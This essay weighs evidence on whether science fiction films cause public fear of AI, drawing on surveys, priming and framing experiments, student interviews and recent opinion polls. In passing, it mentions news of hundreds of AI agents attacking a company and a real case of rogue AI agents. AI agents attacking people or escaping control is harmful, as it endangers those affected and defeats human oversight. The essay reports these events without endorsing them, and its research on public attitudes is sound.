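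Brewer and colleagues suggest that people talk more about menacing machines than helpful ones. Two friends who have watched *The Terminator*, for example, are more likely to discuss Skynet than a helpful film robot, and each conversation may make the danger seem more real. If so, films can increase opposition to AI, but only among people who discuss them, and an annual average for all viewers would not show the effect.

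But the figure of 1.77 probably describes very few people. The published coefficients produce a gap of nearly a point only for fans who have the odd combination of talking about technology nearly every day but hardly ever following news about it. Among fans who follow the news nearly every day, the gap between those who talk and those who don't is about half a point. Following the news also raises a fan's predicted support by about half a point, so a person who watches science fiction, follows technology news and talks about technology nearly every day has about the same predicted support as a person who only watches the films.

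The researchers had not predicted that conversation would turn fans against AI. They had asked only whether viewing and conversation would interact, and they offered an explanation after seeing the result. This is acceptable practice, but such a finding needs a second survey to confirm it. Together, all three interactions raised the share of variation in support that the regression explained from 48.5% to 49.3%, and the researchers warn against making too much of them.

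### Fans can be keen and worried at once

These panel questions combined support for research with opposition to a ban, so they could not identify people who both like AI and fear it. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, measured the two separately in a later survey. In December 2022 they asked 1,035 Americans about AI image generators, which produce pictures from written descriptions. One set of questions measured support for AI art, and another measured belief that the generators would take artists' jobs and steal their styles.

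People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art but also more inclined to hold negative beliefs about it. On scales from 0 to 4, the heaviest viewers scored about 0.4 points higher than the lightest on support (*b* = 0.13 per step) and about 0.2 points higher on negative beliefs (*b* = 0.07). Both results were significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, interest in technology news and other traits. Support for AI art was almost unrelated to expecting it to harm artists (correlation −0.05).

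This result is mixed evidence for the debunking explanation. Heavier viewers can be more worried about AI, and a survey that measures only support may miss this. But these worries were about jobs and theft, which artists were raising loudly in 2022 and which hardly feature in well-known AI films. The researchers note that Hollywood had not yet prominently portrayed an image generator, so films are unlikely to have taught people to worry about illustrators' income. People who followed technology news showed the same pattern more strongly, and both groups held stronger positive and negative opinions. This suggests that both may simply pay more attention to technology and have more opinions about it.

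The survey also included an experiment in which some respondents, before answering, saw a tweet from an artist who said he was "extremely concerned" about a new image generator. The tweet lowered support for AI art, especially among people who watched a lot of science fiction. This resembles the panel finding about conversation, since in both cases fans seem to react more strongly to alarm from other people. But Brewer and colleagues tested four tweets, two outcomes and three traits that might alter the effect, which makes 24 combinations. With that many, one striking result is not very surprising, and it would be worth repeating the experiment before relying on this result.

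### Other frightening technologies

If science fiction generally made people afraid of whatever it portrayed as dangerous, its viewers should be wary of other technologies too. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that do not yet exist, mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and terraforming (making other planets habitable).

Fiction has tended to portray mind uploading negatively. In one episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, an uploaded mind is repeatedly electrocuted, and in another a man keeps uploaded minds as captive servants. Yet people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of developing the technology, by 0.31 points per step on a scale from 0 to 4, and of terraforming, by 0.16 points. Horrifying stories about a technology may still make it look exciting, or people who already like the idea of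 living in a computer may enjoy watching programmes about it.

This survey also measured narrative transportation, or immersion in a story. More immersed viewers were no more supportive of mind uploading, but they were more likely to think that people would develop it. They also thought terraforming more likely, and supported it more. Immersion may therefore affect whether an invention seems possible more reliably than whether it seems desirable. If the same is true of AI, an absorbing film would make superhuman machines seem more likely without determining whether the viewer looks forward to them. A viewer who expects such machines can then fear them, which someone who thinks them impossible has no reason to do.

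Earlier surveys had linked science fiction viewing to support for therapeutic cloning, gene editing and robotic space probes, but in Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young's survey about autonomous weapons, heavier viewers had more reservations. This may be because gene editing can cure disease or do harm, while a weapon that chooses its own targets has few uses that would appeal to a nervous viewer. At least one later paper cites the 2020 panel survey as evidence that science fiction viewers also support AI, but that survey found no overall link in either direction.

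### What the surveys leave open

The surveys about AI also predate recent developments in the technology. The first dates from 2015 and two more from spring 2020, while the one on image generators took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Few respondents had held a long conversation with a machine, and none had read about hundreds of AI agents attacking a company. If people rely on fiction mainly when they know of no other examples of AI, films should have had more influence then than they do now, and the surveys would have been a good opportunity to find it. But a takeover may have seemed too remote in 2020 for even devoted fans to worry about, and more recent events could have made their old films seem relevant.

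Total viewing also combines stories about friendly machines with stories about hostile ones. A *Star Trek* fan and a *Terminator* fan can both say they watch science fiction nearly every day. If the friendly machines reassured the first viewer as much as the hostile ones frightened the second, the two effects would cancel out in the average, and the survey would show no effect of science fiction.

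*Great Expectations?* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2019), a study of what people expect of social robots, found that people who knew of fictional robots they regarded as negative were more inclined to expect robots to become a threat to humans. This finding is more relevant to the claim that science fiction causes fear of AI than any result about total viewing, because it connects a particular kind of robot with a particular fear. But it depends on people's own judgements of the robots, which may reflect how much they already distrust machines. A more trusting viewer may see HAL as a computer with contradictory orders rather than a villain.

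The most serious difficulty is that people choose what they watch. Technology enthusiasts may watch more science fiction than other people, and their enthusiasm could hide some fear that the films have caused. Suppose enthusiasts would have scored 0.3 points above everyone else on support for AI, but years of watching killer robots lowered their scores by 0.3 points. Researchers would then find no difference between fans and other people, even though the films had made the fans noticeably less favourable towards AI. Brewer and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing people with similar attitudes to science and technology, but no questionnaire can measure every reason people watch science fiction.

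Fear of AI can also affect what people watch. Some people who worry about AI may seek out films about it. This would create a link between viewing and fear even if the films had no effect, and it could explain the small correlation in the 2015 survey. Others may avoid such films because the subject upsets them. If enough of them do, a survey will show relatively little fear among people who watch killer-robot films, even if the films frighten many of them.

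## Does showing people science fiction make them more afraid of AI?

In surveys, it is hard to separate the effects of films from differences between the people who choose to watch them and those who don't. In an experiment, researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who watches a film. Suppose they toss a coin for each of 1,000 volunteers and show *The Terminator* to everyone who gets heads. The two groups should contain roughly equal proportions of technology enthusiasts, habitual worriers and people who hate science fiction, and should also be similar in traits that nobody thought to ask about. If the group that saw the film is then more afraid of AI than the other group, by more than chance would explain, the film caused the difference.

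Researchers have run few experiments on this question, and most tested the effect of a phrase, a picture or a clip rather than a whole film. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) describe the effects of dystopian AI stories on how ordinary people see the future as "under-researched".

### The phrase "killer robots"

In his book on autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre wonders how the debate would have gone if James Cameron had not made the *Terminator* films. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes his question about a world without such stories: "would we fear autonomous lethal machines?"

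Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran a survey experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and published the results in 2018. As they describe on Good Authority, they varied the wording of a question and whether people had films in mind when they answered it. These should both matter if films are behind the fear, although no experiment can test how people would feel if the films had never been made.

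Supporters of autonomous weapons complain that the phrase "killer robots" scares people. If this vocabulary version of the claim is right, people should be more opposed to the weapons when a question uses the phrase. Young and Carpenter found no such difference, even after controlling for other factors that might influence attitudes, and an earlier exploratory analysis had found none either.

To test whether the films themselves influenced answers, the researchers used *priming*, which means bringing a subject to mind just before a question to see whether the answer changes. They gave respondents a list of hit films and franchises, several featuring killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about weapons, and half afterwards. Across the whole sample, thinking about the films first made no significant difference to the answers about weapons.

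People who had seen a lot of science fiction films were an exception. They were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and the difference was larger among those who had answered the film questions first.

The link between viewing and opposition is a correlation, because Young and Carpenter did not decide who had spent years watching science fiction. People who distrust military technology may enjoy films that portray it as dangerous. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. It suggests that fans become more hostile to the weapons when they have films on their minds. But it concerns a small group, and it doesn't show whether those fans would have accepted the weapons if they had never seen the films.

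Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans oppose these weapons mainly because of "legitimate fears over the weapons themselves", and less because of scaremongering language. Carpenter had already written in *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) that she was "unconvinced" that films were the main source of the concern, partly because American fiction portrays lethal robots in such varied ways.

The experiment is good evidence against the complaint that campaigners turn the public against autonomous weapons by calling them "killer robots". It is weaker evidence that films have no influence, because people who read "autonomous weapons" may picture a Terminator anyway. If most do, both halves of the sample had films in mind, and comparing them would reveal little about the films' influence.

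The experiment could also have missed a small effect. With 500 people in each half and opinion evenly split, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to six percentage points, so a true effect of three or four points would usually go undetected. An experiment of this kind also can't show that a fear is "legitimate", because legitimacy depends on what the weapons would do.

Later research on autonomous weapons gives the conclusion some indirect support. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* explains that surveys often find the public opposes them, but that in American experiments support depends on the context. Many of those experiments described attacks on terrorists, which may have made people unusually approving. Still, if films had taught people a simple dread of armed robots, the details of the attack should matter less. People seem to consider how an army would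 use the weapon, although opinions this flexible may not rest on deep moral objections either.

### Menacing pictures and alarming text

The March 2020 survey that found no overall link between science fiction viewing and support for AI also contained an experiment. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021) gave all 1,936 respondents a short definition of AI before asking for their opinions. Some also read a sentence claiming AI could "solve many of the world's problems", some read one claiming it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both, and the rest read neither.

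The experiment also randomly varied which pictures people saw. One group saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villainous AI from an *Avengers* film. Another saw an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. A third saw two harmless-looking personal robots, and a fourth saw no pictures.

The pictures had no detectable effect on support for AI when averaged over the different texts, but the text had a small effect. On the scale from 0 to 4, support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.50 among those who read neither sentence, and 2.41 among those who read the alarming one. Only the difference between the hopeful and alarming groups was statistically significant.

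Support differed more between some combinations of text and picture. It was lowest (2.22) among people who read the alarming sentence beside Skynet and Ultron, and highest (2.70) among people who read the hopeful sentence beside the smart speaker and Siri. That half-point gap can't be attributed to the film villains alone, because the two groups also read opposite sentences. They were also the extremes of 16 groups, and the highest and lowest of 16 groups this size would typically differ by about 0.3 points even if the text and pictures had no effect.

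A fairer comparison is among people who read the same alarming sentence. They averaged 2.41 overall, so those who saw something other than film villains must have averaged about 2.48, roughly a quarter of a point higher than those who saw the villains.

This is the best experimental evidence that films amplify fear of AI. It also fits the idea that films and news work together, since the pictures of villains seem to have made an explicit warning more effective. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people needed the text to know what to conclude from the pictures. But the effect was small. The interaction between text and pictures accounted for about 1% of the variation in support, and the warning that the pictures reinforced was about as extreme as possible.

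Obozintsev had tested the effect of a full article two years earlier. In March 2018, 176 students at an American university read an article about software that recognises people's emotions. One version described how the software might improve medical care. Another warned that insurers and employers might exploit data on people's moods. A third version included both passages, and a fourth included neither.

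The warning did not make students more afraid or more worried that AI would threaten human existence. The only significant result was that students who read both passages felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. But Obozintsev ran 36 tests, and about two should be significant by chance alone, so that result may mean nothing.

Obozintsev suggests that students' associations between AI and evil robots may be "so ingrained" that one article could not make them feel better or worse. A simpler explanation is that the article, which warned of insurers raising the fees of customers who seemed depressed, may have been too mild to frighten them. She grants that this is possible, and that she had no way of checking whether the students read it.

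Some evidence also suggests that people's picture of AI is easier to change than she supposed. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the American communications organisation FrameWorks Institute, tested several short definitions of AI, and 21% of participants said afterwards that their understanding of it had changed. The two most effective definitions helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data, and made them focus less on AI as something sentient or conscious. This suggests that the conscious machine seen in films is not firmly fixed in everyone's mind.

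Longer and more alarming texts have much larger effects. In a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 American adults, some participants read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either the risks or the benefits of AI in areas such as jobs, health care, public safety and education. A comparison group read only a definition. On a scale from 1 to 7, the article about risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, and the article about benefits raised it by 0.24. The article about risks also made people more likely to want federal regulation.

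That fall of 0.67 points is, as a share of the whole scale, about five times the difference the alarming sentence made in 2020. Some of the gap between the two results may be due to timing, because AI was a much bigger subject by 2024. But the readers saw no film villains, and many of the worries they read about were mundane, such as pupils no longer learning to write. Claims about what AI might do to schools and hospitals can evidently make people warier of it without any science fiction.

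Someone who thinks science fiction makes people afraid of AI might reply that decades of films had prepared readers to believe the worst. Films could have had that effect for the parts of the article about unfeeling robots, but it is hard to think of one that would prepare anyone to worry about pupils' essays. Researchers could test the reply by giving the same article to people who had just watched a film about hostile AI and to people who had watched something else.

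### Stories about a particular machine

Experiments with actual stories have mostly used stories about machines that are friendly or deserve pity. For *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel had 75 people meet Telenoid, a humanlike robot. Beforehand, some read a short science fiction story, some read a leaflet about the robot, and some read nothing.

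Robots that look almost human tend to unsettle people, a reaction known as the *uncanny valley*. The participants who had read the story found Telenoid less eerie than the other two groups did, apparently because it seemed more human to them. OnFiction (2015), a website on the psychology of fiction, reports that they also found it more appealing. The comparison with the leaflet group suggests that the story had an effect that plain information about the robot did not.

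Among studies of films, the closest to the coin-toss experiment is *Meaning Through Fiction*, in which Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films released in 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his service robot. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, journalists interview a man building a time machine, and robots play no part in the plot. The students found the two films equally absorbing.

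After the film, the students answered questions about robots that care for elderly people, and again about two weeks later. Those who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what such robots could do, by one point on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference was almost as large after two weeks.

The film's effect on whether people wanted the technology is less clear. The students who saw *Robot and Frank* were only 0.16 points more willing to use a care robot, and 0.12 points more willing after two weeks. Neither difference was close to statistical significance. With so few students, the results were compatible with anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two thirds of a point.

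Appel and colleagues nonetheless argue that the film increased acceptance indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of care robots tended to feel that the robots fitted their own values, and students who felt this were more willing to use them. Multiplying the estimates for the three steps (1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79) gives a statistically significant indirect effect of 0.30 points.

But the researchers randomly assigned only the film. The later steps are correlations, and a student who already liked the idea of care robots might give high ratings on every question about them. The film could also have put students off in some other way that cancelled the indirect gain. Appel and colleagues recognise this possibility and suggest that a clearer picture of a new technology can sometimes make people dislike it.

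A darker story had a similarly limited effect. In *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Brandt showed 102 American students part of an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a digital copy of a woman's mind becomes her household assistant. One group saw only the scene in which the copy learns what it is. A second group also saw it endure weeks of sensory deprivation intended to train it to obey its owner. A third group saw both scenes and then saw the copy at work.

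Students who saw all three parts felt more sympathy and concern for the copy than those who saw only the first. Those two groups did not differ in their views on whether humanity would be better off with sentient AI, or in how likely they thought such AI was. Students in every group leaned towards thinking that humanity would not be better off. The episode may have made them think so, but Brandt had no group that didn't watch any of it, so we can't tell.

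In both cases, the story seems to have affected how people saw a particular machine more than what they thought of the technology in general. A viewer can pity a mistreated digital mind and still not want anyone to build one, and someone terrified by HAL might not object to a computer that helps run a spacecraft.

Older adults who recalled more film robots tended to like robots more, but this finding came from a survey, not an experiment. According to Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, S. Shyam Sundar and his colleagues asked 379 people aged 60 to 86 to name up to three films featuring a robot. Those who recalled humanlike robots, or sympathetic ones such as WALL-E, were less anxious about robots.

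Everyone named at least one film, so the survey could not compare people who knew film robots with people who didn't. An experiment could randomly assign people to recall frightening robots, friendly robots, or something unrelated, then measure each group's anxiety.

### What a single viewing cannot settle

None of these experiments randomly assigned some people to watch a frightening film about AI and others to watch something else, which is the comparison most relevant to the debunking explanation. The experiment with a full-length film used a gentle comedy about a helpful robot, and Appel and colleagues accept that a story in which technology is the dangerous result of human hubris might have more negative effects. Their results therefore don't show that *The Terminator* is harmless.

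A convincing experiment would also need far more people. If a film raised fear by a fifth of a standard deviation, about the difference that a typical correlation in cultivation research implies, researchers would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Appel and colleagues had fewer than 30 in each group. Bingaman and colleagues had over 450 for each set of pictures, so their failure to find an effect of pictures alone is more informative. But glancing at a logo and two robots is much less exposure than watching a two-hour film.

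Several of the experiments measured attitudes that have little to do with a machine takeover. Some asked whether students would accept a robot carer in old age or found an android creepy, and the answers are weak evidence of whether those students expect AI to escape human control. Young and Carpenter asked about weapons, which people might oppose because a machine could shoot the wrong person. Obozintsev asked directly about a threat to human existence, but her participants had read a news-style article about emotion recognition, not fiction.

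Another difficulty is that these researchers, apart from Appel and colleagues, measured people's reactions straight after the phrase, picture or story. If films work through the availability heuristic, the effect should be largest then, and a small immediate effect would count against the debunking explanation. If they work through cultivation, a single exposure should do almost nothing, and these experiments would miss the effect.

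Most participants had also seen films about dangerous AI long before they took part, so showing a Terminator to American adults in 2020 tests the effect of one additional exposure to this kind of science fiction.

*The As-If Machine* (2026), which studied a different subject, suggests that prior exposure matters. Participants used prompts from an AI system to develop stories about how a distant policy risk might affect them. People who felt closer to the risk afterwards held different attitudes from those who felt less close, and the difference was about 50% larger for satellites than for science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage, so people probably had firmer opinions about it already. If stories about AI work in the same way, they would have had the most influence when people had heard little else about AI. An experiment today would need participants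 who had not already been exposed to the films or the news, and young children would be the easiest to find.

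## What do people say they fear, and how do they use films when they say it?

If people got their fear of AI from films, the reasons they give for it should resemble film plots. They should worry mostly about machines that seize power or exterminate humanity, and less about things that no famous film portrays, such as electricity bills. Why people mention a film also matters, because someone can bring up Skynet as a prediction, an illustration or a joke.

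### The first thing that comes to mind

One test comes from a March 2020 survey in which Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 Americans to type what first came to mind about AI. Two people independently sorted the answers into categories, and an answer could go into more than one. Nearly half the respondents made a general remark about technology, often just "robots" or "computers". About 13% mentioned a danger and 11% mentioned science fiction, but only about 1% mentioned both.

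If thinking of a film and thinking of a danger were unrelated, about 27 people, or 1.4% of the sample, would have mentioned both by chance. So people who named a film seem to have been no more likely than anyone else to name a danger. But this comparison is slightly biased against the debunking explanation, because someone who typed only "Skynet" had presumably thought of a danger, even if the answer counted only as science fiction.

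A more generous count would include everyone whose answer resembles the plot of *The Terminator*. The end of the world or an AI takeover came up in 56 answers (about 3% of the sample), and the Terminator or Skynet in 35 (about 2%). Even if no one mentioned both, the two groups together are less than 5% of respondents. Takeover was still the most common specific danger, ahead of surveillance (39 answers) and job losses (38), as someone who blames films would expect.

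People who mentioned a danger were 0.26 points less supportive of AI, on the 0-to-4 scale, than otherwise similar people who didn't. Naming a film did not predict opposition. People who followed technology news closely were less likely to mention fiction, perhaps because they had other examples.

Respondents mentioned dangers more often than benefits (13% against 9%), while news stories that year mentioned benefits more often. Films might explain the difference, which would challenge the view that they have little influence. But heavier science fiction viewers were no more likely than others to mention a danger, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that people also use their own reasoning and ideas from the wider culture.

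We can't learn much more than this from one-line answers. The 554 people who mentioned robots may have been picturing anything from a Terminator to a robot vacuum cleaner. People with room for only one thought may also have left out the film that inspired it, or a fear that would have emerged a minute later. And people were asked what came to mind, which is not always what they are afraid of.

An earlier British survey, reported in *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), produced even fewer mentions of films. It asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 14 mentioned fiction, and only two of those named *The Terminator*. About 8% expressed anxiety, many of them with a single word such as "scary" or "creepy". A quarter mentioned robots. The researchers think this may be partly because films usually give AI a body, but they considered 14 mentions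 of fiction too few to draw any conclusion about its influence.

### Imagining a disaster and expecting one

People have much more room to explain themselves in an interview. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, for 30 to 60 minutes each. None was studying a scientific or technical subject or working in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. They interviewed half the students in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the other half in 2024 and 2025.

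Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. About a third of the students used a well-known title in place of a description, expecting the interviewer to know the plot. When the interviewer asked one of them to imagine a distant negative future, she said, "Like the Matrix!"

Some people who mentioned films had not seen them. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Another never watched science fiction but knew about machine takeovers from other people and internet jokes. This supports the objection that surveys underestimate the influence of films by counting people who rarely watch them as unexposed.

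Fifty out of 60 is a far higher proportion than the 11% in the American survey, but the students had a different task. Interviewers asked them to describe a very bad future involving robots and AI, up to a century away, which is hard to do without borrowing from fiction because nobody has lived through such a future. The figure shows how readily people turn to films when asked to invent a disaster, but not how often they have films in mind when they worry about AI at other times.

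Vicsek and Pinter designed the interviews to separate *imagination* (what people can picture) from *expectation* (what they think is likely). The students first described a very bad future and a very good one, without having to consider whether either would happen. In another part of the interview, they said what they expected.

The bad futures were vivid and had plots. One student described a world in flames, with people fighting a civil war against robots and the survivors living in small settlements. The good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with better health care, or a home where machines cooked and washed up. More than half the students said the bad future was easier to imagine. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of stories in which AI makes the world better.

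The students did not expect the futures they could picture most clearly. Most thought film plots greatly exaggerated a real problem, while six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two thought it highly realistic. The students generally considered the worst scenarios improbable and 100 to 200 years away, and thought a moderately good future, with robots helping around the house, was more achievable. One student said she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection didn't think things would turn out that way.

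This matters for the causal premise because people are rarely afraid of something just because they can picture it. People who have seen *Jaws* can imagine a shark in a swimming pool, but most of them still swim. These students thought a helpful robot more likely than a robot war. If people judged the likelihood of an AI disaster by how easily an example came to mind, as the availability heuristic suggests, the students should have thought the opposite.

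Films may still have influenced what the students expected. A student who thinks *The Terminator* exaggerates a real problem may have got the idea that there is a problem from the film, and without such films some students might never have wondered whether machines could escape human control. Films could also influence people by leaving out AI's benefits, since someone who weighs a vivid danger against a vague benefit may give the danger too much weight.

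But several of Vicsek and Pinter's findings suggest that films can also make people less worried. The students placed a takeover a century or more away, which gave them little reason to worry about it now. A few had become more positive about AI in reaction to the films' gloom. The researchers also point out that people may dismiss a genuine danger because it sounds like a film plot.

The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on fiction. Many in the first group had never used any AI more advanced than an assistant such as Siri, and some didn't regard that as real AI. By 2024, many students had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by computers. Some found the films more believable now that a machine could converse fluently, while others thought that using one had shown how exaggerated the films were.

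This fits the idea that people use fiction mainly when they have few other examples of AI to think about. But the two groups were small and made up of different people, and the news about AI had also changed. Vicsek and Pinter warn that young, educated people may be less afraid of AI than others. The students they interviewed were mostly calm about a takeover, and people who are terrified of one may use films differently.

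### Shorthand and jokes

Hughes and Kitzinger (2008), in *Science fiction fears?*, studied how people use fiction to talk about other technologies. They held 20 group discussions with 133 people in England and Wales about genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology (engineering at a minute scale). At the time, scientists and policymakers blamed stories such as *Frankenstein* for public fear of these technologies, much as Huang and others now blame science fiction for fear of AI.

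The participants named more than 40 books and films, and Frankenstein came up unprompted in about half the groups. They often used the name as shorthand for a more general worry, such as that scientists were arrogant, greedy or tampering with nature. A person could have stated that worry without mentioning Frankenstein.

Some people used fiction to make fun of fear. One woman said the term "Franken foods" always made her laugh because it suggested that monster carrots were going to chase people down the street. She was mocking people who opposed GM crops, but someone who only counted references to Frankenstein would have taken her remark as a sign that fiction had turned her against the crops.

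Fiction had a bigger role in discussions of nanotechnology, where it was often the first source people could recall and sometimes the only one. The fiction they recalled was not always frightening. One participant remembered tiny robots healing an android in *Star Trek*, and others remembered *Fantastic Voyage*, in which a shrunken submarine travels through a human body.

Hughes and Kitzinger concluded that the public's attitude to a technology depended less on fiction than on how the news first presented it, including who was developing it and why. Their count of references to fiction in the British press over six months gives this some support. Fiction appeared in 26% of articles about nanotechnology, compared with 9% of articles about GM crops, yet GM crops met far more public opposition in Britain. But people were about to eat the crops, which may have made them more cautious regardless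 of the news coverage.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because no famous film is about a rebellion of GM crops, while machine rebellion is one of the best-known plots in science fiction. But the discussions show why a mention of a film is weak evidence that the film caused a fear. To interpret the mention, a researcher has to know what the speaker was trying to say.

### Jobs, misuse and survival

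Polls are better than interviews for finding out which fears are most common. In the British survey, Cave and colleagues also asked 1,078 people how concerned or excited they felt about eight possible effects of AI. The two most concerning, at 51% each, were that machines might replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships, and that people might come to prefer AI's company to one another's. The possibility closest to a film plot, that computers might become "more powerful than us", came third at 45%.

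A takeover was therefore a common worry in Britain before ChatGPT, though not the leading one. The wording was also milder than a film plot, since it didn't include computers attacking anyone. Respondents also worried about some of the supposed benefits. The prospect of AI as a perfect friend, always ready to listen, concerned 30% and excited only 11%.

Job losses feature heavily in American polls from 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expected it to create more. Job loss was also one of the main reasons for concern when Pew asked in 2021.

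Other common worries are even further from the typical killer-robot film. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes a March poll by Quinnipiac University in which nearly two-thirds of Americans thought AI would make education worse. Sixty-five percent opposed building an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. A slight majority also opposed the military using AI to select targets, a worry that does have a counterpart in films. But the poll took place after reports that the Pentagon had used AI in operations in Venezuela and Iran, so this worry could have come from the news instead.

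Many people also distrust those who make or regulate AI. In a May poll of 2,064 adults, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found that large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power and to replace workers. Two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use. This distrust could come from Americans' daily dealings with real technology companies, or from science fiction, where sinister corporations are common.

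Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. About as many expect job losses, but the jobs question asked people what they thought would happen, whereas a person can be somewhat concerned about a disaster that they think has a one in a hundred chance of happening.

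The same poll asked people which of two sources of harm to humanity concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a September poll of 2,051 adults, most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use it to harm others.

Since 73% were concerned about survival and 52% were more worried about human misuse, at least 25% of the public must be in both groups. The concern about survival therefore can't all be fear of something like Skynet. Those people may imagine a terrorist using AI to design a weapon, or a government losing control of a war. Fiction has plenty of human villains with dangerous machines, but the usual complaint about science fiction is that it makes people afraid of the machines themselves.

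These polls are mixed evidence for the debunking explanation. A third of Americans worry more about autonomous AI than about its human users, which is the fear we would expect if films were responsible. The most common fears, about jobs and misuse, have less to do with the killer-robot plot. Even a fear that closely resembles a film plot may have another source. Quinnipiac ran its September poll after public warnings about rogue AI agents, and anyone who had followed the news that summer knew of a real case.

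The wording of polls also makes it hard to tell how much people think about extinction. In 2020, only about 3% of Americans named a takeover or the end of the world when they could write anything they liked. A pollster who asks whether AI might threaten human survival has already raised the possibility, and many people who say they are concerned may not have thought about it that week. Some of the difference between the answers to open and direct questions must be due to wording, and some may be due to six years of progress in AI. Pollsters could find out how much each matters by repeating the open question from 2020.

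### Do people know what influenced them?

A defender of the causal premise can reply that none of this matters much, because people don't know where their fears come from. Someone may sincerely say she is worried about misinformation when years of killer-robot films have made her uneasy about anything called AI. She would then be giving a respectable reason for a fear she already had from the films.

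Good evidence shows that people can be wrong about what influences them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own choices by guessing a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would.

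Eight of the 60 students interviewed in Budapest said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up without prompting. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people who believe they are unaffected by science fiction may still draw on it.

But they may draw on it without having been frightened by it. Someone who calls a mean landlord a Scrooge did not learn to dislike meanness from Dickens. Likewise, the seven students could have known the films and found them useful for describing a bad future, and still been right that the films had not changed what they expected.

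The figures for the other students make this more likely. Fifty students mentioned science fiction unprompted and seven of them denied that it had influenced them, so the other 43 were among the 52 who reported an influence. So 83% of those who reported an influence mentioned science fiction, compared with 88% (seven out of eight) of those who denied it. With only eight people in one group, this difference means nothing. But if mentioning films were a good sign of their influence, students who reported an influence should have mentioned them noticeably more often. Either the students misjudged what had influenced them, or mentioning a film is a poor measure of its influence.

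People may also overestimate the influence of films. The idea that Hollywood has taught everyone to fear robots is very familiar, and a student who has to explain unease about AI may cite it because it sounds plausible. Some students seem to have misjudged themselves in another way. One said a good future was easier to imagine because he wanted it to happen, and Vicsek and Pinter suspect that wishful thinking lay behind several such answers.

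People can be right that science fiction influenced their views of AI without saying how it did. *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023) asked 121 people whether science fiction had influenced their views of AI, and 113 said that it had, at least slightly. Yet 59% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives, and only 27% expected a negative one. When they described possible harms, the common themes were corporate greed, growing inequality, and people becoming too dependent on AI to think for themselves.

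The sample was far from typical, since Santos and colleagues recruited people through online forums about science fiction and AI and through their own contacts, and at least a third of the respondents had doctorates. Several respondents said science fiction had helped them think about new uses for AI or about ethical problems, whereas this group should have been unusually fearful if science fiction frightened people whenever it influenced them. The researchers asked how much science fiction had influenced respondents, but not whether it had made them more hopeful or more afraid.

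Doubts about self-knowledge therefore aren't enough to support the premise that films cause fear of AI. If people are poor judges of what influenced them, we should distrust the 52 students who said films had affected them as well as the eight who said they hadn't. A hidden influence would still have to show up elsewhere, for example as greater fear among people who have seen more of these films, and the surveys that looked for this found at most a small link.

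## Can science fiction explain who worries about AI and when worry grew?

If films cause the fear of AI, that fear should rise after frightening films appear and be greater in groups that watch more science fiction and in countries where Hollywood films are popular. These comparisons may also reveal an effect that surveys of individual viewers miss because nearly everyone has absorbed the same stories.

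### The jump in 2023

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* tracks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes Americans more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since, at 51%, 50% and, in June 2026, 52% again. The share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9% over the whole period.

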